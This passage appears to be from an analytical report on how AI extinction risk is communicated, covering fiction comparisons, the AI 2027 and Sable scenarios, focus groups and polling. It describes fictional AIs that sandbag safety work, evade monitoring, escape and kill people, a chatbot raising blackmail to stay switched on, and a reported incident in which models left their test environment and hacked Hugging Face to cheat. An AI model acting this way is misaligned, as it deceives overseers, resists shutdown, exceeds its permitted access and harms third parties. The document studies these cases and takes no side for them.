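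Worden overreached when he looked for more precedents to show that the asteroid danger wasn't fiction. He said there was evidence of two other large strikes in the 20th century besides the one that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908. The astronomer David Morrison replied that both were probably spurious.

NASA reached its goal of finding 90% of the large asteroids at the end of 2010, and in 2016 it set up an office for planetary defence. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg note in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* that the office followed the 2013 explosion of a meteor over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Official acceptance of the threat hasn't guaranteed funding or fast progress. Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of the objects over 140 metres wide within 15 years, but Landis and colleagues report that more than 60% of them remain undiscovered.

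### Other reasons for the two successes

Both issues involved something people could observe. Anyone could watch footage of a drone strike or use a small telescope to see the marks a comet had left on Jupiter. Geologists had also identified the crater in Mexico left by the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs. Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can usually calculate its path decades ahead, but nobody can predict an AI system's behavior that way. AI catastrophe has precursors too, but nobody has observed an actual case, as astronomers did when the comet hit Jupiter.

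Even so, asteroids are the more encouraging precedent for people who worry about extinction, because officials took up the extreme version of the danger. In the 1990s NASA adopted the goal of finding the very large objects that could threaten civilisation. Campaigners against killer robots had set aside the extreme version of their own concern.

It is hard to say how much the presentation contributed in either case. The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in the same week that Human Rights Watch published its report. After that, it would have been difficult to tell a diplomat that the subject was imaginary, whatever the campaigners called it. The size of Human Rights Watch may also have mattered. Carpenter had argued earlier that a weapons issue tends to spread among campaign groups once a well-connected organisation adopts it. If so, the campaign might have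 done just as well with a duller report title and no robots outside Parliament.

Both issues came to be taken seriously, so they have the same selection problem as the story of de Forest. Advocates of some other strange-sounding cause may have written long legal reports and joked about the films without persuading policymakers.

The closest thing to a comparison is autonomous weapons before and after 2012. The films were the same and the stigma was presumably similar, but the organisations that had refused to take up the issue in 2009 were campaigning on it by 2013. However, drone warfare had expanded and military robots had improved in the meantime, so the subject would probably have sounded less like fiction by then even if nobody had tried to change its image.

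## How AI risk writers separate their scenarios from Skynet

Unlike the campaigners against killer robots, people who write AI catastrophe stories can't leave out the loss of control to machines, so they try to tell the story in a way that doesn't bring Skynet to mind. Three well-known texts show how: Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay he wrote while an alignment researcher at OpenAI; *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form from April 2025; and the story of an AI called Sable, which fills the middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September. These texts are evidence only of what their writers believe works on readers.

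### Slow failure instead of revolt

Christiano thinks failure will probably look different from the "stereotyped image of AI catastrophe", in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. His own scenario starts with an existing problem in large organisations, where people chase what they can measure. A police force can cut the number of reported crimes without preventing any. Machine learning makes this worse because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep those that raise the measure.

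Companies would make a growing share of their profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces would make people feel safe by hiding their own failures. Investors would grow richer on paper while their advisers tricked them into thinking the money was affecting the world. For a while, people would notice some of these problems and fix them. Eventually the problems would become too complicated for people to fix, and they would hand the work to systems that also pursue measurable goals, with no clear date on which humanity lost control.

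Christiano's essay contains no robots, and although the AI systems in its second half seek power, he explains this without consciousness or hatred. Training searches through many possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because doing a good job is how it gets influence. If testers then favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence. He compares these systems to corrupt bureaucrats and to "companies obsessed with growth", which can crush their rivals without being conscious.

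Christiano's scenario still has some things in common with Skynet. He thinks the slow failure could end in a sudden one, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, when automated systems break down one after another. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens. He also writes that if AI progress is fast enough, his expectations "start to look more like the caricature". The difference between his story and the film therefore depends partly on his guess about the speed of AI progress, and a reader who expects faster progress than he did in 2019 has reason to expect something closer to the film.

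Christiano admits that the early stages of a gradual failure would look much like corporate lobbying, and that educated people would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. This makes the story easy to believe but not very frightening. It is also hard to picture, and the students in Sherman's experiment who struggled to picture an illness thought they were less likely to catch it.

### Dates, notes and two endings

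*AI 2027* starts with a burrito. In its first entry, for mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents that can order one on a delivery app but have to check with the user before paying. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. (The others joke that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".)

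The story then goes month by month through most of 2027. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses each AI to help build the next. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4's training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest, so it cares about success and treats the company's rules as an annoyance. Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare it to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must.

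Agent-4 "doesn't do anything dramatic like try to escape its datacenter", as a machine in a film would at this point. It has no reason to, because OpenBrain already trusts it with cybersecurity and with designing its successor, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. Agent-4 gets caught because, oddly, copies of it get better at some safety research when an older AI adds random noise to them, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its intelligence to do that work badly.

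AI 2027 states the assumptions its story depends on, which films usually don't do. Dozens of notes and side panels explain why the writers chose each step. One panel covers "neuralese", a technique that lets an AI reason in its own internal numbers instead of written words, so people could no longer check its reasoning by reading it. A single word-like unit chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits of information. The model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers of about that size, so passing on the whole state could carry over 1,000 times as much. The writers acknowledge that, as far as they knew, no leading company had put this into its best models. They also say that if the first AIs to automate research still think in honest English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

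Precise dates make it possible to check a forecast later. Kokotajlo's shorter scenario from 2021 got many things wrong but correctly predicted broad American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The dates also caused trouble. In July 2025 the team added a note that moved its median forecast back by a year and a half. In November it added another, "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its medians were somewhat later. Someone can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still think the event will probably come later. Lifland's own median for an AI that could outdo the best programmers was 2030, which few readers of a story called *AI 2027* will have guessed. The 14-month wait in the As-If Machine experiment caused a similar difficulty.

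AI 2027 splits into two endings after a worried employee leaks the evidence against Agent-4 and a committee has to decide whether to stop using it. In one, OpenBrain races on, and in the other it slows down and people stay in control. The two endings show readers that the outcome depends on a decision, which a single plot can't do. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first, from what seemed most plausible to them, and then asked what would most likely have led to something better.

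### Admitting that the details are wrong

All three texts say that events won't go as described. Christiano writes that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". Kokotajlo's team says it has set itself "an impossible task", like predicting the course of a third world war. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through the details is valuable even if that particular version is unlikely. He said the team therefore aimed for as much plausibility as it could get at that level of detail.

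Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest, writing in *Resources for Part II*, on their book's website, that the Sable story "isn't a prediction". In the story, a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on hard mathematics problems. Sable learns to think in ways the company's monitoring doesn't detect, and steers its own training so that later versions share its aims. Copies of Sable escape, steal cryptocurrency, rent computing power and recruit people who believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but, a month later, gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, humanity gives Sable more and more computing power, until Sable no longer needs humans.

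The two men point out that a few choices are enough to make a story improbable. If a story has 20 steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. They argue that this doesn't matter if nearly every other path also ends in extinction. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing, but they had no room for them.

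Yudkowsky and Soares also invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. By the same arithmetic, that story would also have a probability of about 1%, whichever side is right. Detailed stories therefore can't show which kind of ending is more common, and the claim that most paths lead to ruin needs other support. They accept this, writing that the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case".

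More strangely, they admit that they made the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They expect the real future to be full of odd details that no reader would believe, just as someone in 1925 would have struggled to believe an account of social media and obesity, so they left such details out. This is a frank explanation of how to write for people who use the absurdity heuristic, but it makes their case hard for a critic to challenge, because they can benefit from the story sounding plausible while also saying they expect the future to sound implausible.

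### Putting the objection into the story

*AI 2027* brings up the science fiction objection twice. In the scenario, most academics, journalists and officials still underestimate AI in May 2027, partly "because it sounds like science fiction". By October, things that sound like science fiction "keep happening in real life", and people in the White House are frightened. The scenario thus attributes an objection readers might raise to fictional officials who turn out to be wrong.

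The device is clever, but it isn't an argument, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues decided what would happen to the officials. Anyone it persuades is generalising from fictional evidence. *AI 2027* does offer some real evidence in a footnote, which points out that the last decade is full of things that sounded like science fiction and then happened, but it doesn't say how many other such things failed to happen.

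The same footnote describes the opposite approach, taken by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In an essay forecasting AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would make a century of progress in a decade, he tried to avoid "sci-fi baggage" and told people who expected even more that they needed to "touch grass". Kokotajlo's team admires the essay but predicts that important people will still be talking this way once such AI exists. On that view, "sci-fi" refers to whatever goes a little beyond the speaker's own forecast.

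### What the reviewers said

Many people described *AI 2027* as fiction, and several of them didn't mean it as a criticism. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a newspaper column from the week it came out, called it a "detailed fictional scenario" while noting Lifland's record of accurate forecasts. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* offered two ways to read it, as a forecast or as "speculative fiction" meant to convert the reader, and recommended both. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praised it as "a really impressive scenario/forecast". Readers still noticed that it was a story despite its notes and dates, but these may have helped them see it as a forecast too.

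The Sable story had a rougher reception. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* described it as a "near-future sci-fi scenario" and thought the book's argument urgent but "not well developed". The most interesting criticism came from someone who shares much of the worry. In Scott Alexander's *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he wrote that any story about superintelligence will sound like science fiction, but that it should be the kind in which "everything sounds eerily normal", closer to *The Martian* than to *Star Wars*. He had joined Kokotajlo's project because he thought it managed this. The Sable story, he wrote, sounds like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". (He was comparing it with his own work, so he wasn't a neutral judge.)

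Alexander objected that the plot depends on "parallel scaling", an invented technique that makes Sable much cleverer the more chips it runs on. He thought this rigged the story in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares's view that one AI will turn dangerous all at once, whereas more moderate people expect many competing AIs to improve over years. He also disliked the twists, because the secret copies, the stolen cryptocurrency and the AI boyfriends each give a reader another chance to think that the story "sounds kind of crazy". He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were still answering critics from 2005, who said that nobody would be stupid enough to connect such an AI to the internet. People have since connected AIs to the internet, and he thought the objection no longer deserved a serious answer.

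Yudkowsky and Soares defend the plot on their website, though in general terms and not as a reply to Alexander. They depicted Galvanic as fairly careful, according to the site's list of questions, "to provide a challenge to Sable". In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped from its opening to its end. So the twists are there because the humans make things difficult for Sable. A story with a careless company would have fewer twists, but as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, it would also move much faster. A sudden leap to superintelligence is hardly what Alexander meant by "eerily normal".

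His complaint about parallel scaling is stronger, and another retelling of the story supports it. AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a 40-minute film about the book. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the film leaves out parallel scaling and neuralese. Its Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, like the chatbots people already use. The filmmakers say they wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough, and that they aren't criticising the book's realism. If that is right, the story didn't need parallel scaling, and including it gave sceptical readers an invention to object to.

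A fictional AI modeled on current systems can become outdated as those systems change. In the book, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back to avoid attention. The video dropped this detail, partly to keep its Sable closer to existing AI. Williams reported that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026.

Other critics objected to using a story at all. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, argue that a book with such a title should be full of evidence, but that this one relies on "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies", with one of its three parts devoted entirely to Sable. This is a better objection than "that's a movie plot", because making Sable less cinematic wouldn't answer it. Yudkowsky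 and Soares can reply that the story was never meant as evidence, but they then have to defend the first part of the book against the charge of vagueness.

People who take AI risk seriously disagreed about whether weak parts of the book mattered. Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, was tempted to welcome anything that draws attention to the danger, but insisted that "details matter". *Contra Collier on IABIED* agreed about the details but found her review disappointing. Transformer's *Book Review* had hoped for a book that would wake everyone up and concluded that this one "is not that book". In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a reader who wasn't persuaded by the book's thesis still called the first two parts, including the Sable story, the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* set these matters aside,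 arguing that the only question worth asking about such a book is whether it is correct.

Reviews are a poor guide to how a story affects ordinary readers. Most of these reviewers already knew the arguments and were judging how the book would affect other people.

### Sandberg's options and what they cost

In his Oxford Uehiro Centre essay, Anders Sandberg, who described the silliness heuristic, offered researchers four ways to avoid triggering it and was candid about their drawbacks.

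Researchers can describe AI risk in language so dull that newspapers don't bother to misrepresent it. One writer suggested the phrase "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions". But the public, officials and funders won't care about work described this way either.

AI risk writers could talk only to important people, but education and status don't protect anyone from the heuristic, and Sandberg thought important people were often more worried than others about looking foolish or crossing a political line. Donors have tried a version of this approach, spending hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to urge elite institutions to take the danger seriously, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The money put people into AI companies, think tanks and the federal government, but the public still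 ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI.

Sandberg's least favorite option was to play down everything that sounds radical. High-impact research is supposed to find unexpected things, and researchers who hide such findings soon spend their time trying to silence colleagues who mention them.

Sandberg preferred to build up slowly, first showing good judgement on ordinary questions and then leading people from one reasonable claim to the next until they accept something they would once have laughed at. AI 2027 proceeds this way from a burrito order to Agent-4. But this approach takes far more time than an interview allows, and Sandberg warned that in many cases it "may take a lifetime or more".

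### ControlAI's script

In *Handling Common Reactions*, ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, gives its supporters a script for talking to strangers. When someone says "this sounds like science fiction", the supporter should acknowledge the concern, show what AI can already do and mention "impossible" technologies that became real.

The script lists three failed predictions. Thomas Watson of IBM said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. Ken Olsen, the founder of a computer company, said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to want a computer at home. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that no combination of known materials and machinery could make a practical flying machine.

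The list is weak evidence. Nobody has found a good source for Watson's remark, and Olsen later said he had meant a computer that would run the whole household. Even if all three quotations were accurate, somebody chose them because they turned out wrong, which is also the problem with Yudkowsky's example of de Forest. An equally short list of premature predictions could include I. J. Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Memory also distorts the record, but in the opposite direction. Sandberg told a reader that when a silly-sounding risk does come true, people sometimes admit that they dismissed it but never that they laughed.

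The examples also address the wrong doubt. All three men misjudged whether a technology would work or sell, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who fully expects AI to become extremely powerful can still think that the idea that it will kill everyone comes from a film. A list of dangers that people once ridiculed, such as asteroid impacts, would be more relevant to that person.

### Speaking without embarrassment

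Soares thinks the main problem is the speaker's own embarrassment. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written a few months before the book came out, he argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so they will treat the belief as shameful if the speaker does and are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker does. He advises mentioning that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies share the concern, and asking a dismissive listener what he knows that those people don't.

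Soares tells of a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He was afraid that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought the process could start within three years.

Soares's better evidence comes from asking people to endorse the book. Of seven national security professionals he remembers approaching, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Soares also reports that celebrities mostly ignored his emails, most people who work in AI declined to comment, and his attempt to record every request "quickly devolved into chaos". Seven people is a very small sample, and those who agree to read a book about extinction may already be sympathetic.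 But endorsers publicly put their names to the claim, which poll respondents don't have to do.

Some members of Congress, by contrast, praised the book privately but would not do so in public at the time. This fits the social claim that people who accept the warning will keep quiet about it, although politicians have other reasons not to endorse a book that calls for an international ban. It also suggests that people who hear the warning feel some of the embarrassment, as well as those who give it.

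Soares and a friend disagree about why SB 1047 failed. The friend helped write the California bill, which would have required AI companies to file safety reports, and Soares had wanted it to be explicit about extinction. When the governor vetoed it, the friend thought this proved Soares wrong, because the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary red tape, and that there was something "fishy" about people who expect everyone to die and ask for annual paperwork. He admits that they both saw the same events as support for what they already believed. The friend later found the endorsements surprising, but pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

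Speaking about the danger without embarrassment is different from treating it as obvious. A listener who has never heard the arguments may well take "obviously" as a refusal to explain them. Soares grants part of this, saying that by "cowardice" he means hiding what one believes, and that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

### Embracing the comparison

Some people in the field would rather accept the comparison to *The Terminator*. A March 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled "AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not". The scenarios give this view some support. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. Somebody who has heard that the danger is nothing like the film might feel misled after reading that. It would be more accurate to say which parts of the film are wrong, such as the sudden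 self-awareness and the long war that humans could win.

People who avoid the comparison can point to an interview with JD Vance. According to Soares, shortly after Vance read *AI 2027*, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and specified that the question was not about "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance called it a good question and said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He took the question seriously after the interviewer set Skynet aside, but he might have done so anyway, since he had just read a scenario about this choice.

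Video makers have less reason to be careful, because drama attracts viewers. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel about AI has over 300,000 subscribers, made a video about a chatbot that, in a test by Anthropic, raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to stay switched on. The video flopped. He then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. He has since moved from industry news towards stories of AI takeover, which he told The Philadelphia Inquirer evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, used to lose people's attention by using technical terms. Now he tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die", and says they usually want to hear more.

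Drama attracts views and curious strangers, which is useful to ControlAI, whose own channel had drawn only about 8,000 views since the start of 2025. An episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. But the people who watch these videos, or even make them, don't necessarily believe the warnings. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, told the newspaper that he takes every view of the subject seriously, and that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

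## Does pointing to current systems and real incidents help?

Grounding means connecting a scenario to AI systems or behaviour that already exist, or to incidents that have already happened. Campaigners against killer robots did this by pointing to armed drones, and ControlAI, in its script, tells supporters to show strangers what AI can already do. An incident in July 2026 gave people who warn about AI a much stronger example.

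While OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, the models left their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get material that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the immediate damage as limited, but observers called the incident the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

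The day after OpenAI's admission, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote about the incident under the headline *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. He compared it to science fiction to show how remarkable it was. The resemblance was no reason to doubt the incident, since OpenAI and Hugging Face had both confirmed it.

People judge what is possible partly by precedent, so an AI breaking into a company might make larger dangers more believable. But they may not see a break-in as similar to an AI taking over the world.

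### The Engagious focus groups

The most direct evidence comes from Engagious, an American consultancy that tests messages on focus groups. It ran "dial tests", in which listeners turn a dial to show how they react to each part of a message, with conservative and liberal men and women. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

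The script began with problems people already worried about, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then raised catastrophic risks and ended with six proposals, including government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Engagious expected listeners who agreed about the familiar problems to be more willing to believe in the catastrophic risks. Sandberg had recommended much the same gradual approach.

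In the first round, the script's reason for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported the six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the script could win support for regulation even when its most alarming part didn't persuade people.

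For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped treating the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. It had not expected to need a real example of harm.

The same account also reminded participants of films and television. They mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, particular episodes of *Star Trek*, and *Maximum Overdrive*, a 1986 film in which lorries and other machines start killing people.

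### What else changed in the second script

Engagious credits the incident, but the second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". If Marc Garlasco, the disarmament campaigner, was right that it helps to mention the films first, the acknowledgement might have made conservatives more receptive even without the incident. Engagious made both changes at once, so its results can't separate their effects.

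Leaving out the executives may also have helped. Quinnipiac University's September poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Listeners who suspect Altman of promoting his own products might accept a warning only if it doesn't cite him.

In the second round, Engagious also changed the first part of the script. The original claim, that AI was making people dumber, hadn't persuaded users who didn't feel any dumber. The new claim, that AI was dehumanising, scored much better. People may be more receptive to the part about extinction if the start of the script irritates them less.

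Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or how they scored the messages. Readers can't tell how large the "sizable" effect was, or whether two sets of participants would have differed by that much anyway. The firm also wrote the script and judged its success. It found the arguments in an opposing, optimistic script weak, but a better-written version might have done better.

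Most participants in August first heard of the incident from the script, so news coverage between the rounds probably didn't cause the change. This gives the firm's explanation some support. The incident was public during both rounds, because OpenAI had admitted responsibility a week before the first, although Engagious says its full extent became known only later.

It is less clear which dangers participants came to believe in. The script listed three future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself. Engagious says the "future problems" became more plausible but doesn't give results for each. The incident bears most directly on AI acting by itself, since nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. But participants horrified by the incident could also have been thinking of what a criminal or a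 foreign government might do with such a model.

### Can films come to mind while belief rises?

In August, participants said the script reminded them of half a dozen films, but according to Engagious, they also found the dangers more credible. That would be surprising if people believed a warning less when it resembled fiction. The result fits the earlier survey experiment in which support for AI was lowest when people saw Skynet next to a warning about extinction. Films might help people picture the danger, and real incidents might give them a reason to think something like it could happen.

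The focus groups only suggest this, because Engagious describes the reactions of whole groups rather than of each person. Suppose that in a group of ten, five people joke about *The Terminator* and remain unconvinced, while the other five never mention a film and become worried. The group would show more talk of films and more belief, although no individual had shown both. Matching each person's dial scores to their comments would show whether any individual did.

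Participants also hear one another. After one person says "Terminator", the next can easily say *I, Robot*, so a long list of titles could come from a single conversation. Engagious itself suspects that people named films because Hollywood had just come up in the script.

Even if the same people did both, the result might not apply to a scenario that has no incident behind it. A listener who says "This is like *The Terminator*" about a forecast for 2030 may mean that somebody made it up, but they can hardly mean that about an event they already know took place.

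### Polls before and after the incident

National polls could show whether the incident changed opinion outside a focus group, but only if pollsters asked the same question before and after July, and few did. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has results for every year since 2021, but its latest survey ended on 28 June. The second of two surveys in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's admission. Both are useful mainly as baselines for a later survey. Quinnipiac and YouGov have results from September.

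| Pollster and answer | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI could end humanity | 46% (April 2023), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (September 2026) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February and March 2026) | 39.5% (June and July 2026) |
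| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | About the same (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

Quinnipiac ran one poll before the incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation and another after them, but it asked about daily life. Someone could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily life any worse.

YouGov asked about the relevant concern, that AI could end humanity. Unless moderates became much less worried, that concern must have been higher in September 2026 than in June 2025, but the figures don't show when it rose. YouGov had also reported in summer 2025 that the same measure rose six points in three months that year, with no comparable incident to explain it. A rise of that size after July 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the incident caused it.

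Comparing polls over time also requires the same wording. Early in 2026, YouGov found 41% of respondents concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That figure doesn't measure the same fear as a later one about AI would, because respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons or an engineered virus.

In Engagious's focus groups, the incident won over conservatives whom the executives had failed to convince, but YouGov found that the share of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity was no higher in September 2026 than in 2023. Their concern may have fallen and then risen again, since overall concern had fallen by March 2025. Or the incident may persuade conservatives who hear about it from a carefully written script, while most others never hear of it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey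 conducted from 18 to 21 September, reports that 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats.

Most of Engagious's participants hadn't heard of the incident three or four weeks after OpenAI admitted it. If the wider public was similar, the incident can't have changed national opinion much by then, however persuasive it was to people who knew about it. A survey that recorded who had heard of the incident would be more useful than another national average, especially if it had also asked the same people about extinction beforehand.

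Annenberg is well placed to do this because it interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. A third survey of them would show how each person's answers had changed since the incident, but Annenberg would have to add a question about extinction.

Opinion seems to have moved quickly in September. Franzen reports that a chart from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, dated the day after Coxon resigned, led the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal to describe "a year's worth of changing attitudes about AI in one week". Even if the questions were leading, they would distort every week's results in roughly the same way, so the change could still be real. The change came about seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, so the resignation is a likelier cause than the incident.

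Most Americans also didn't need persuading. In October 2025, 63% already thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, according to a Yahoo News and YouGov poll cited by SmarterArticles. The incident may have mattered more to the minority who doubted this, or to people who believed it without giving it much thought.

### Experience with AI that already exists

Communicators can also point to systems that people use every day. The largest change in Pew's figures came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose by 14 points. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so people may have been reacting to a product they could try. But the one-sentence statement on extinction and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google also came in 2023, and we can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings using Pew's annual figures.

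Using AI might make people more worried about it or less. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools fairly often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the United States, compared with 29% of heavy users. The surveys asked different questions, and a heavy user could expect AI to help the country for years and then destroy it. The kinds of people who used AI had also changed. Many users in early 2023 were enthusiasts who followed the subject closely, while by 2026 most people used AI at least occasionally, and those who didn't may have avoided it because they disliked it.

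The Argument saw another sign in its poll that experience matters. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with the magazine, worried that it would take "a crisis" for the public to treat AI as urgent.

### Politicians who changed their language

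Some politicians began to speak differently in September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The idea that AI could cause extinction had previously been almost absent from the Senate floor.

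None of this shows that the incident changed anyone's mind. Cruz spoke seven weeks after OpenAI's admission and two days after a resignation post with more than 100 million views. Stronger evidence would be a politician who had dismissed the danger as science fiction before July and mentioned Hugging Face when retracting that view, but Lichtenberg names no such person.

The response closest to the incident was a letter in late July. In it, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories knew the technology well, and many had probably been worried for years, so their letter is weak evidence of how sceptics reacted.

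One of Lichtenberg's two other explanations for the change in September is the unpopularity of data centres, which gave politicians a reason unrelated to extinction to criticise the AI industry. Annenberg's figures support the timing, since opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, before most people could have heard of the incident.

The other is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, which leads more of them to repeat it. Both true and false claims can spread this way, so the attention Coxon received isn't evidence for or against his warning. A cascade could also weaken the social stigma, because once a Republican senator has called extinction by AI scary, the next official to do so risks less ridicule.

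Coxon made the comparison with fiction himself. He told Fox News that the technology was "basically out of science fiction" and called for international cooperation, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative site that treated the warnings as hysteria. Franzen reports that President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Department of War all dismissed concerns that AI was developing beyond human control. A real incident in July and insiders' warnings in September did not persuade them.

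### People who doubted OpenAI's account

An incident can support a warning only if people believe it happened as described. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) presented OpenAI's account as a familiar case of a huge technology company using "scare tactics" to manipulate the public. The article cited John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Microsoft later invested $1 billion in the company. Thickstun described the pattern as "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is".

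OpenAI can't easily have invented the attack, because Hugging Face had announced it five days earlier and reported it to the police before it knew whose models were involved. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also said that the attack had happened autonomously. OpenAI had something to lose by admitting that its models had broken into another company. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, called the break-in a crime.

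People have more reason to doubt how impressive the incident was. OpenAI chose the wording of its announcement, and Booth found several experts who thought missing details made the severity hard to judge. The public didn't know how long the models had been running, whether they had worked together or what instructions they had received. Another disadvantage of a warning from the industry is that someone who already believes AI companies exaggerate danger to attract investors can see the announcement as an example of this.

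Precise details in an invented scenario give readers something to reject, as the 14-month wait for a doctor did. Readers may also dispute the details of a real attack, but they can check those when investigators publish more.

### From a breach to a takeover

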